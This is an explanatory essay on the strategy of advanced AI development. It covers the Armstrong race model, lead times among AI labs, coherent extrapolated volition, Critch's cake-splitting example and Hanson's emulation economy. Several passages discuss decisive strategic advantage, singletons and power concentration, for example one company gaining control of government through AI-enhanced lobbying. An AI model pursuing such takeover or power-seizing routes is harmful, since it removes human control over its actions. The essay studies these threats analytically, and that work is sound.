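His evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past three centuries one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. If progress became ten times faster, a three-year lead might give the same advantage as thirty years had. If it became a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He thought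 a company could keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries while using everything others published.

Christiano answered that companies that traded would move much faster than those that hoarded, because trade would give them access to other firms' discoveries and to physical capital.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field makes 100 discoveries a year, so a three-year lead amounts to 300 discoveries and a thirty-year lead to 3,000. If the field speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead amounts to 3,000 discoveries and is as powerful as a thirty-year lead used to be. But a leader with 300 more discoveries than its rivals is now less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it has to increase that lead to 3,000 discoveries while everyone else is speeding up too.

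This is hardest when most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which help its rivals just as much. Kokotajlo decided that his main argument had failed, but he still thought a decisive lead was possible. He thought it most likely if, for example, one company did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He added that such a company would not have to fight the American government, because it might gain control of the government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism.

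### The race model

In their race model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that nothing the runners-up do afterwards matters. They use the model to study how much safety the teams will give up to be first. It first appeared in a technical report in 2013, then in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

The model has these parts:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c. The value of c is random and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
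- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

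The range μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Abandoning all precautions raises a team's score by 1. If μ is 0.1, that extra point is enough to beat any fully careful rival, however skilled. If μ is 10, it makes up for only a small difference in skill.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. The Nash equilibrium is then a safety level s that no team wants to change while the others keep to it. Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

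A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε overtakes its best rival only if its score was less than ε behind. Capability is spread evenly over a range of length μ, so this happens with probability ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI succeeds with probability s. Losing to an equally careful team is worth s(1 − e). The difference is s·e, so the expected gain from reducing safety is ε·s·e/μ.

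The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In those cases it now has an extra probability ε of causing a disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n·e)

If μ is at least n·e, the formula gives 1 or more and every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

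In a larger field, a team gains just as much from cutting corners but risks less, because it was less likely to win without doing so.

If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose 0.4 and still have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

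### How information raises the risk

The teams' safety choices depend on what they know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(n·e − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second-place team. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety slightly below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s·e is no greater than Δ. The leader can set s as high as Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken, so it takes few precautions when its rival is close.

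The table gives the chance of disaster according to these formulas when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every case the model covers, the race is safest when teams have no information. With public information, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it brings the top two closer together, as Hanson observed of ordinary firms. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), so with μ at 2 it falls from about 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

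The effect of partial information is less regular. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if everything is public. Extra teams can even lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a larger field.

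Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. Keeping capabilities secret can also lower the risk, but they acknowledge that it may make trust harder to build.

The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It assumes that every team dislikes every other team equally, that capabilities are independent, and that precautions only slow a team down. Real developers learn from one another's research, and a company whose customers pay for reliability might gain an advantage from some safety work.

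The danger in this model comes from the number of human groups. Every team may be building an AI, but only the winner's AI matters, and the model does not include how AIs behave towards one another. If five teams merged into one that ran five AIs, the race would end and the modelled risk would vanish. The risk would also vanish without enmity, because teams that do not care who wins have no reason to cut corners. Critch and Krueger later included unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe.

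### How long leads last now

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and July 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

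These figures are for individual models, and a company can lose first place to its own next model. Epoch AI also lists record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI set the first record on that list with o1-mini in September 2024 and broke it with o1 in December. By the time Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record at the end of March 2025, OpenAI had held it for more than six months, twice as long as o1 alone had. OpenAI's o3 took it back sixteen days later.

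The leading companies have stayed close together. In the table that accompanies the finding about GPT-4, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the table does not show which model was better.

The developers following the leaders are months behind them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months found in October 2025. Open-weight models are those anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

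Whether such short leads could be decisive depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI capability doubled every six months, a model seven weeks ahead would be about 20 per cent more capable than its rival. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would make it 128 times as capable. The true leads may be longer, because companies can use a new model internally before releasing it.

A takeoff that fast would require AI to greatly speed up AI research. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two contributors to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, which has caused a lot of confusion. For example, engineers who use AI to write code for the next AI have created a feedback loop, but progress could still slow down if each new discovery is harder to make than the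 last.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops: a technological loop, in which discoveries in one field of research help the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years.

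Both loops run through the wider economy, so many companies could advance together during explosive growth, much as Hanson expected. This result therefore does not show that one company would pull ahead. That would happen only if the feedback inside one project were strong enough by itself and its rivals could not copy or buy the results.

There are signs that AI is speeding up its developers' work. Epoch AI examined code contributions to OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. The analysis covers one project, and writing code is only part of AI research.

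According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If AI were already making research much faster, we might expect that line to curve upwards. But a point on the index is not a fixed amount of ability, so a straight line could hide accelerating progress. The index also can't include a company's internal advances until the company lets others test the model.

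## Coherent extrapolated volition: treating humanity as one principal

In the race model, teams cut corners because each would hate to see a rival's AI succeed. Nine years before that model appeared, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal he hoped any careful team could accept, whoever built the AI. An AI with this goal would work out what people would want if they knew more and had matured together, and it would act only where those wishes agreed. CEV would make humanity as a whole the AI's single principal, the economists' term for someone on whose behalf an agent acts.

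### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition". A helper who knows where the diamond is and still gives Fred box A has obeyed him without helping him.

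Extrapolation means imagining that Fred gains something he lacks and asking what he would then choose. In the box example, he lacks one fact. Yudkowsky also imagines asking Fred, this time a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, how to write the code of a safe AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and the different people he might become would probably write different AIs. But even without that education, he would not want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

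Extrapolation covers character as well as knowledge. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Three terms describe how far anyone can trust such a prediction.

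| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Nobody can predict a single answer | There is a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The wishes contradict themselves | Fred would not want a banana if he got one, and would complain if he didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to the person today | Fred would agree at once about box B, but a very distant wish would simply baffle him |

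Yudkowsky thought that people acting on a friend's behalf should rarely go far beyond what the friend currently wants, because we predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

### From billions of people to one set of instructions

CEV would apply the same method to everyone alive:

1. The AI models people's minds, in as much detail as it needs, and the ways people influence one another.
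2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were.
3. It looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people whose wishes are neither muddled nor spread, with no strong disagreement on the other side.
4. It acts on the wishes that cohere and leaves other choices open.

Coherence differs from a majority vote because the strength and clarity of wishes count too. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but a crude one illustrates the idea. Suppose that, of a hundred people, sixty favour a plan with a strength of 1 each and ten oppose it with a strength of 8 each. Support totals 60 and opposition 80, so the AI does not carry out the plan.

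Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block something than to command it. His example was an 80 per cent chance that our far-future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the problem for a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

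Yudkowsky revised part of this scheme within two days and left the revision in the published essay. He realised that he had been describing a pleasant world to live in as well as a process for finding out what world people want. CEV needed to be only the process, which might then rewrite or replace itself. Rules that force compromise are hard to remove later, because people would have to compromise over removing them, so he removed the rules about minorities and blocking from the essential design. He allowed that they might return in a form that did not obstruct improvements. He called the essay obsolete but kept the idea.

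Yudkowsky (2004) explained in *Re: Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message from June, that the AI's own decisions would approximate what extrapolated humankind would decide. The AI would not study humanity's wishes and then decide how to satisfy them, as a servant would. An AI whose fixed goal was to satisfy human wishes might alter people to make their wishes easy to satisfy.

Living people would not give this AI orders. Yudkowsky did not want it to argue with them or even show them its reasoning, because he thought they should work out their own philosophies. It would not need to represent each person separately, since a statistical picture of humankind might be enough for emergency help. By the ARCHES definitions, most of humanity would be affected people, and CEV fits only loosely under multi/single delegation, in which several stakeholders share one AI system. The programmers would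 direct the AI until they set it irrevocably in motion. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over later, once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions.

### Why a single goal might prevent a fight

The case for CEV rests on three premises, although Yudkowsky does not list them this way:

- If people knew more and had matured together, their wishes would agree on the things that matter most.
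- The AI acts only where those wishes agree, so it need not take sides where they conflict.
- One AI is powerful enough to act for everyone, and no rival can undo its work.

If all three are true, one AI could serve billions of people without its builders choosing whose values to follow. An AI that met the third condition would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or close to one.

Yudkowsky expected agreement partly because some disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hateful wishes cancel out while kind ones reinforce each other. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both cared about everyone.

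One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's goals. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Other people would not want a programmer to listen to Dennis, but they can't reasonably tell the programmer to give them the world instead. Yudkowsky asked what general advice they would give the programmer if they could not mention their own names.

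Yudkowsky imagined a group of al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a safe superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. They could not expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they might tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself, and to include the whole world in case his own errors were too deep for that to fix. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice, so each side would have a reason to follow it.

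Yudkowsky's later page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his preferred figure into an AI, and both would reject a figure halfway between. But they could agree to let the AI weigh the evidence. Yudkowsky notes that such agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows the answer.

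If CEV worked, it would lower the enmity that drives the race model. If each team expected a rival's AI to serve it nearly as well as its own, enmity might fall from 1 to 0.2, and the five uninformed teams that chose a safety level of 1/5 would choose complete safety instead. But each team would have to believe that its rivals would run CEV and run it correctly. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether two careful projects would find something to fight over. He worried more about careless projects, whose AIs would kill everyone whatever their builders' politics.

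### Will people's wishes agree?

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted the premise about agreement. A prediction of the future is a set of possible futures with different probabilities, and he argued that there might be no single collective volition that holds across all of them.

LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky as explaining that "coherent" describes which wishes the AI acts on and doesn't promise that an extrapolated volition will be coherent. For example, nearly everyone might want an AI to stop other machines from killing them but disagree about the best pizza topping. The AI would then prevent the killing and let people choose their own pizza. Yudkowsky would suspect a flaw in any method that found no agreement even about staying alive.

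This reply works better for minor choices, such as pizza, than for politics. If two peoples claim the same valley and their extrapolated wishes still conflict, a powerful AI that leaves the matter alone favours whoever holds the valley now. CEV is therefore much more promising where people face a common danger than where they compete for the same thing.

Other writers wanted to drop the extrapolation. Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent aggregated volition*, proposed finding a compact, consistent set of values close to those people actually hold. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, illustrate the difference with Bob, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV leaves out Bob's desire to kill because of his aspiration, while Goertzel's method leaves it out because few people share it and it fits badly with the rest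 of human values.

Goertzel's method requires less guesswork about people who do not exist yet, but it loses much of the protection that extrapolation offers. If most people are wrong about which box holds the diamond, a summary of their present values may contain the same mistake. Goertzel and Pitt later preferred the name "coherent blended volition" to make clear that they did not mean an average. A blend should combine the essential parts of differing views, and the people concerned must agree that it includes enough of their own views. This requires the negotiation among many parties that CEV was supposed to avoid.

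Hibbard instead proposed recognising people's happiness and unhappiness and combining them using a formula that gives more weight to unhappiness and to the long term. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would surely be able to tell people from drawings. That reply is incomplete, because an AI can know the difference and still pursue drawings if its training gave it a goal that drawings satisfy.

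Bostrom discussed CEV in *Superintelligence* alongside the more direct idea of telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. Yudkowsky objects to that idea because programmers need to give the AI a question it can compute, and the word "right" does not specify one.

Hibbard's strongest criticism is that if the wishes failed to agree and the AI shut itself down, nothing would stop other developers from building a superintelligence by other means. He also expected the American government to seize any small project that came close to success. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a professor whom the government threatened after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. CEV covers what a winning project should do with its power but does not help the project win or keep that power.

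### Who counts, and who can stop it?

Coherent extrapolated volition requires choosing whose wishes to extrapolate, and Yudkowsky chose all living humans. He left out other mammals because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and because people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. He left out the dead partly because they can't withdraw political support. He included young children and tribes who have never heard of AI because they will live in the resulting future and ignoring them would be unfair. If most people's extrapolated wishes favoured including chimpanzees or the dead, the AI could add them later.

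Yudkowsky considered giving each person a separate AI-assisted wish, but thought this was a poor starting point. A collective process can decide to leave individuals alone, but individuals with fixed rights over only their own affairs could not rewrite the rules for everyone, so any mistake by the programmers would be permanent. He also worried that a process guided only by a six-month-old's present mind might find no wish to grow into a human adult.

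Yudkowsky acknowledged that the collective version carries a risk of tyranny. If 20 per cent of people care about fairness and the other 80 per cent are selfish, the majority might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, since this would harm none of the voters. The majority might also vote to exclude the minority.

Yudkowsky's questioners wanted a guarantee of basic rights. He refused to write one into the starting process because the programmers would then be imposing their own opinions on everyone, and he expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He did accept an off switch, in which a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but not change it.

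He later described a more elaborate check:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, who can accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would disregard others if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes accept or reject the new result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down.

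This gives the people who built and paid for the AI a veto that nobody else has. They can't choose the outcome, but rejecting it leads to a different process, so they have some influence over which future follows. Outsiders might reasonably fight for a place among the contributors, and CEV was meant to remove that kind of motive.

The method of combining wishes can also give a small minority enormous power. Yudkowsky had looked to Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each viewpoint has limited influence and can spend it on the decisions it cares about most. In 2023 he added a note accepting an objection by Thomas Cederborg. In the original version, each member of the parliament has a chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 per cent of members genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a failed negotiation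 gives heaven with a probability of 99 per cent and hell with a probability of 1 per cent, its value to an ordinary person is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is slightly worse than getting nothing at all. The 1 per cent could therefore demand every resource in return for not creating hell, and the others would be better off agreeing. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start negotiations from that baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

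By then he no longer recommended CEV for a first superintelligence. He thought the first should carry out a limited task that removed the immediate danger, and that a project's members might be able to agree in advance to attempt CEV next.

### When principals hold different beliefs

CEV tries to turn many people into one before the AI acts. Economists have another way to serve several people at once, which is to leave their wishes separate and give each a weight. If Alice's satisfaction with an outcome is U₁ and Bob's is U₂, an agent serving both can choose whatever makes this sum as large as possible:

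w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ show how much each person counts. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this method. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making another worse off. Harsanyi's theorem shows that if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a weighted sum with fixed weights.

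Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights fail when the principals' beliefs differ. In his example, which also appears in Critch and Russell (2017), *Servant of Many Masters*, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

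Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 according to their own beliefs. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't offer it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore splits the cake whenever r is between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever the colour. Above 2/3 Alice always gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two choices tie, but even if the robot breaks the tie by colour, one of them can expect no more than 20.

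Critch's solution multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot saw. If both start at 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it.

Smaller disagreements can matter too, if the robot makes enough observations. Suppose Alice is only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob only 60 per cent sure of green. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot still splits it. Now suppose the robot also looks at the plate before deciding, and that Alice and Bob have the same beliefs about the plate's colour as about the cake's and treat the two colours as independent. If both are red, the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31, so Alice gets the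 whole cake. Each of them expects 20.4 from this policy, slightly more than the 20 from always splitting. An AI that runs for years will make far more than two observations, so a small difference in beliefs could eventually give one partner nearly all the influence.

In Critch's result, the partner who predicts better gets more of what he or she wants, in addition to being believed. Alice's knowledge of cakes helps her because she and Bob agreed to terms that each expected to benefit from, not because she is hungrier or more deserving than he is.

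CEV partly avoids this problem. If everyone "knew more", most disagreements about facts should disappear, and Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are correct again once people share the same beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem still does not determine which weights the AI should use. Real people also still disagree about facts when they decide whether to accept CEV. Yudkowsky's imaginary terrorists accept it because they expect wiser people to turn to Islam, while he expects something else. Both sides can welcome the plan only because each thinks the extrapolation will prove its own view right. That is close to a bet, and the losing side may regret it. Critch and Russell's policy has the same weakness, since it lasts only if the partners are willing to honour it after they know who has won.

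Critch wanted to make joint ownership of an AI attractive enough that nations would share one instead of racing to build their own. He acknowledged that Pareto optimality is not enough for that. A robot that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would be better off buying his own. A nation will compare its share of a joint AI with what it could get alone, and it has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone in order to win a larger share.

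## Hanson's emulation economy: very many minds copied from few people

In his 1994 essay on uploads and his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described a future in which a few people are copied into billions of separate minds. Between the two, he also built a growth model around this scenario. It is nearly the opposite of coherent extrapolated volition, which would merge billions of people into one set of instructions.

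In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that researchers might learn to emulate a brain while still having no idea how to write an intelligent program from scratch. He compares emulation to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it uses. To emulate a brain, she would need a good model of how each small unit (such as a cell or synapse) behaves. She would also need a scan of one particular person's brain, showing how the units connect and what state each is in. If emulation came first, human skill would remain scarce and valuable, but it would be stored as a computer file.

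### From one lawyer to ten thousand

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what it could earn. When wages are high, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its fees. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage falls to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

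The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 contract lawyers earn $100,000 each, and clients go on spending the same $100 million a year however many lawyers there are. Running a copy costs $10,000 a year in hardware, electricity and loan repayments, and our lawyer would work for just enough to cover this. With 2,000 lawyers the wage is $50,000, so making another copy is still profitable. Copying stops at 10,000 lawyers, when each earns $10,000. The human lawyers can't live on that and have left, so all 10,000 are copies.

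Clients now get ten times as much legal work for the same money. But the $100 million that the lawyers used to spend on themselves now all goes to the people who own the computers, the power stations and the land under them, or who lent the money to buy these things.

Most lawyers might find this appalling and refuse to take part, but wages would still fall if a few were willing and couldn't agree among themselves to keep pay high. Suppose one of them needs less rest and can do the same work on $8,000 of hardware. She undercuts the others, and the market settles at 12,500 lawyers, all copies of her. Copies could also borrow money to train for other trades, so wages would fall in professions where nobody had yet uploaded.

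Hanson expected lenders to speed up this selection by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would be outcompeted, as would those who copied themselves for company. In the long run, the most successful uploads would be those who got the best financial return on all their spending, including spending on leisure.

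### Why growth speeds up

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put this mechanism into a standard model of economic growth. He had announced an early version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The model covers any machine that can take over human jobs, whether or not it began as a brain. Output Y depends on four ingredients:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

- A is the general level of technology.
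- L is labour, by humans and by machines that can replace them.
- K is ordinary capital, such as factories and education.
- M is the computers that help workers do their jobs.

The exponents α, β and γ measure how much each ingredient matters. Hanson cautiously set them at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumed that each year technology improves by 1 per cent and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year.

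As long as machines cost too much to replace people, labour grows only as fast as the human population. The steady growth rate is then:

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent a year

The economy doubles every 16 years. The division reflects reinvestment, because output buys capital and computers, which produce more output.

Once machines are cheap enough to replace people, anyone can add workers by buying hardware. Labour's 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02, and the term for the human population drops out:

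(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent a year

In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every 18 months. Labour was once the input that nobody could produce faster, but its price now falls faster than that of any other input.

In this model wages fall as quickly as computer prices do. After six years, a worker earns an eighth of the original wage, which ruins anyone who lives on wages. The workforce, nearly all of it machines, is about 120 times as large. The economy is about fifteen times as large, so someone who owns a constant share of everything is about fifteen times richer.

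The result for wages changes if people insist that real humans provide some services, perhaps for the status of having a human waiter. If such work keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it.

Wages would rise at first, because computers that do only a few jobs make the remaining jobs more valuable, and would fall only later. This is how Hanson reconciled his forecast with two centuries in which machines mostly raised workers' pay. The switch could be quick. In a version of the model with many kinds of jobs, machines go from doing a quarter of them to three quarters in four years if people's advantage over computers is only three times greater in the harder jobs than in the easier ones.

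Hanson argued that such growth rates were not absurd, citing his own extrapolation from economic history. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, though he warned that the uncertainty was large. That date has passed, and world output still grows by a few per cent a year.

### A month to double, and trillions of minds

In the 2016 book, Hanson chose a much shorter doubling time of one month, for two reasons. Factories and machine shops take roughly one to three months to make machines worth as much as those they contain, and he expected further innovation to shorten this. He also noted that farming societies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies far faster than farming ones. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month.

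In his 2016 Econlib review of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan called this its "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning laws, scarce minerals and a shortage of good sites could hold up construction, and that any task ems did badly would have to wait for slow biological humans. He said he would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's growth rate. The historical argument is thin, since it rests on two jumps, and Hanson called it a weak clue. But the fall in wages doesn't depend on it. Our lawyer's wage falls because copies are cheaper to make than lawyers are to train, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

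Scott Alexander's admiring but critical *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) puts the em population in the trillions within a few years. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expected all of them to be copied from a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, mostly chosen from the most productive on the planet. He thought so few people would supply all the variety the economy needed.

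| Hanson's text | Doubling time of the economy | Number of minds | Number of original people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 1994 | No figure | Billions | Perhaps a few dozen |
| Growth model, about 2001 | 18 months | Growing faster than output | No figure |
| *The Age of Em*, 2016 | One month | Trillions | A few hundred to a thousand |

Hanson's 1994 figure of a "few dozen" depended on brain scanning being very expensive, or on computers being so cheap that the first uploads could run very fast and gain long experience before anyone else was uploaded. He concluded that people who cared about equality should want uploading sooner, because delay would let computers get cheaper and so increase the advantage of being first.

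The summary on the website for *The Age of Em* describes ems who live in a few hot, crowded cities and run much faster than human brains. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task, and whole teams are often copied together. The era might last a year or two by the calendar, which would be thousands of years to the ems.

### Is a clan one agent or thousands?

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a copy clan, and describes it as "a natural candidate unit for finance, reproduction, legal, liability, and political representation". Clans suit finance because a lender who has dealt with 4,999 copies of someone knows a good deal about the next one, and can discourage default by refusing to lend to any member of a clan in which one copy has deliberately failed to repay. In 1994 Hanson expected some clans to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and he thought a member of a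 million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thought competition would favour superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. One reason was that such groups could do things that self-interested workers would resist.

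If an em thinks best at ten in the morning, after a good night's sleep, a superorganism could save her state at that moment and start a fresh copy for each short job, deleting the copy when the job was done. All the work would then be done by copies at their most productive, and Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over. The superorganism could also try a new teaching method on a million copies, keep the best pupil as the template for the next round and delete the others. An em who feared deletion would try to escape from either scheme.

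Resetting would also keep the group loyal. Copies start with identical motives, which the group can test as thoroughly as it likes before making more copies. Each copy agrees to be replaced by a fresh one before its values can drift.

This could spread even if some people refused to accept deletion. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a modest gain in productivity lets one group outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it. In war, a superorganism could accept the loss of 90 per cent of its members, because it could replace them as soon as it had new hardware.

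Shulman thought this made a singleton easier to form. One trusted person, copied billions of times, could staff an army, a police force and a civil service whose views never changed, with enough officers to assign one to every resident. Rival superorganisms could also form a singleton by agreement. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and resetting the inspectors regularly would stop them from carrying secrets home. He thought such a singleton could stop competition from eroding human values, but could also impose a permanent tyranny.

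Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that ordinary property rights and contracts would deliver most of these gains. Before being copied, an em could agree to a life that ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and it would not have to be loyal to the clan to keep that agreement. He observed that organisms and small teams share values closely but nations much less so, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale, and even people whose values match perfectly can coordinate badly.

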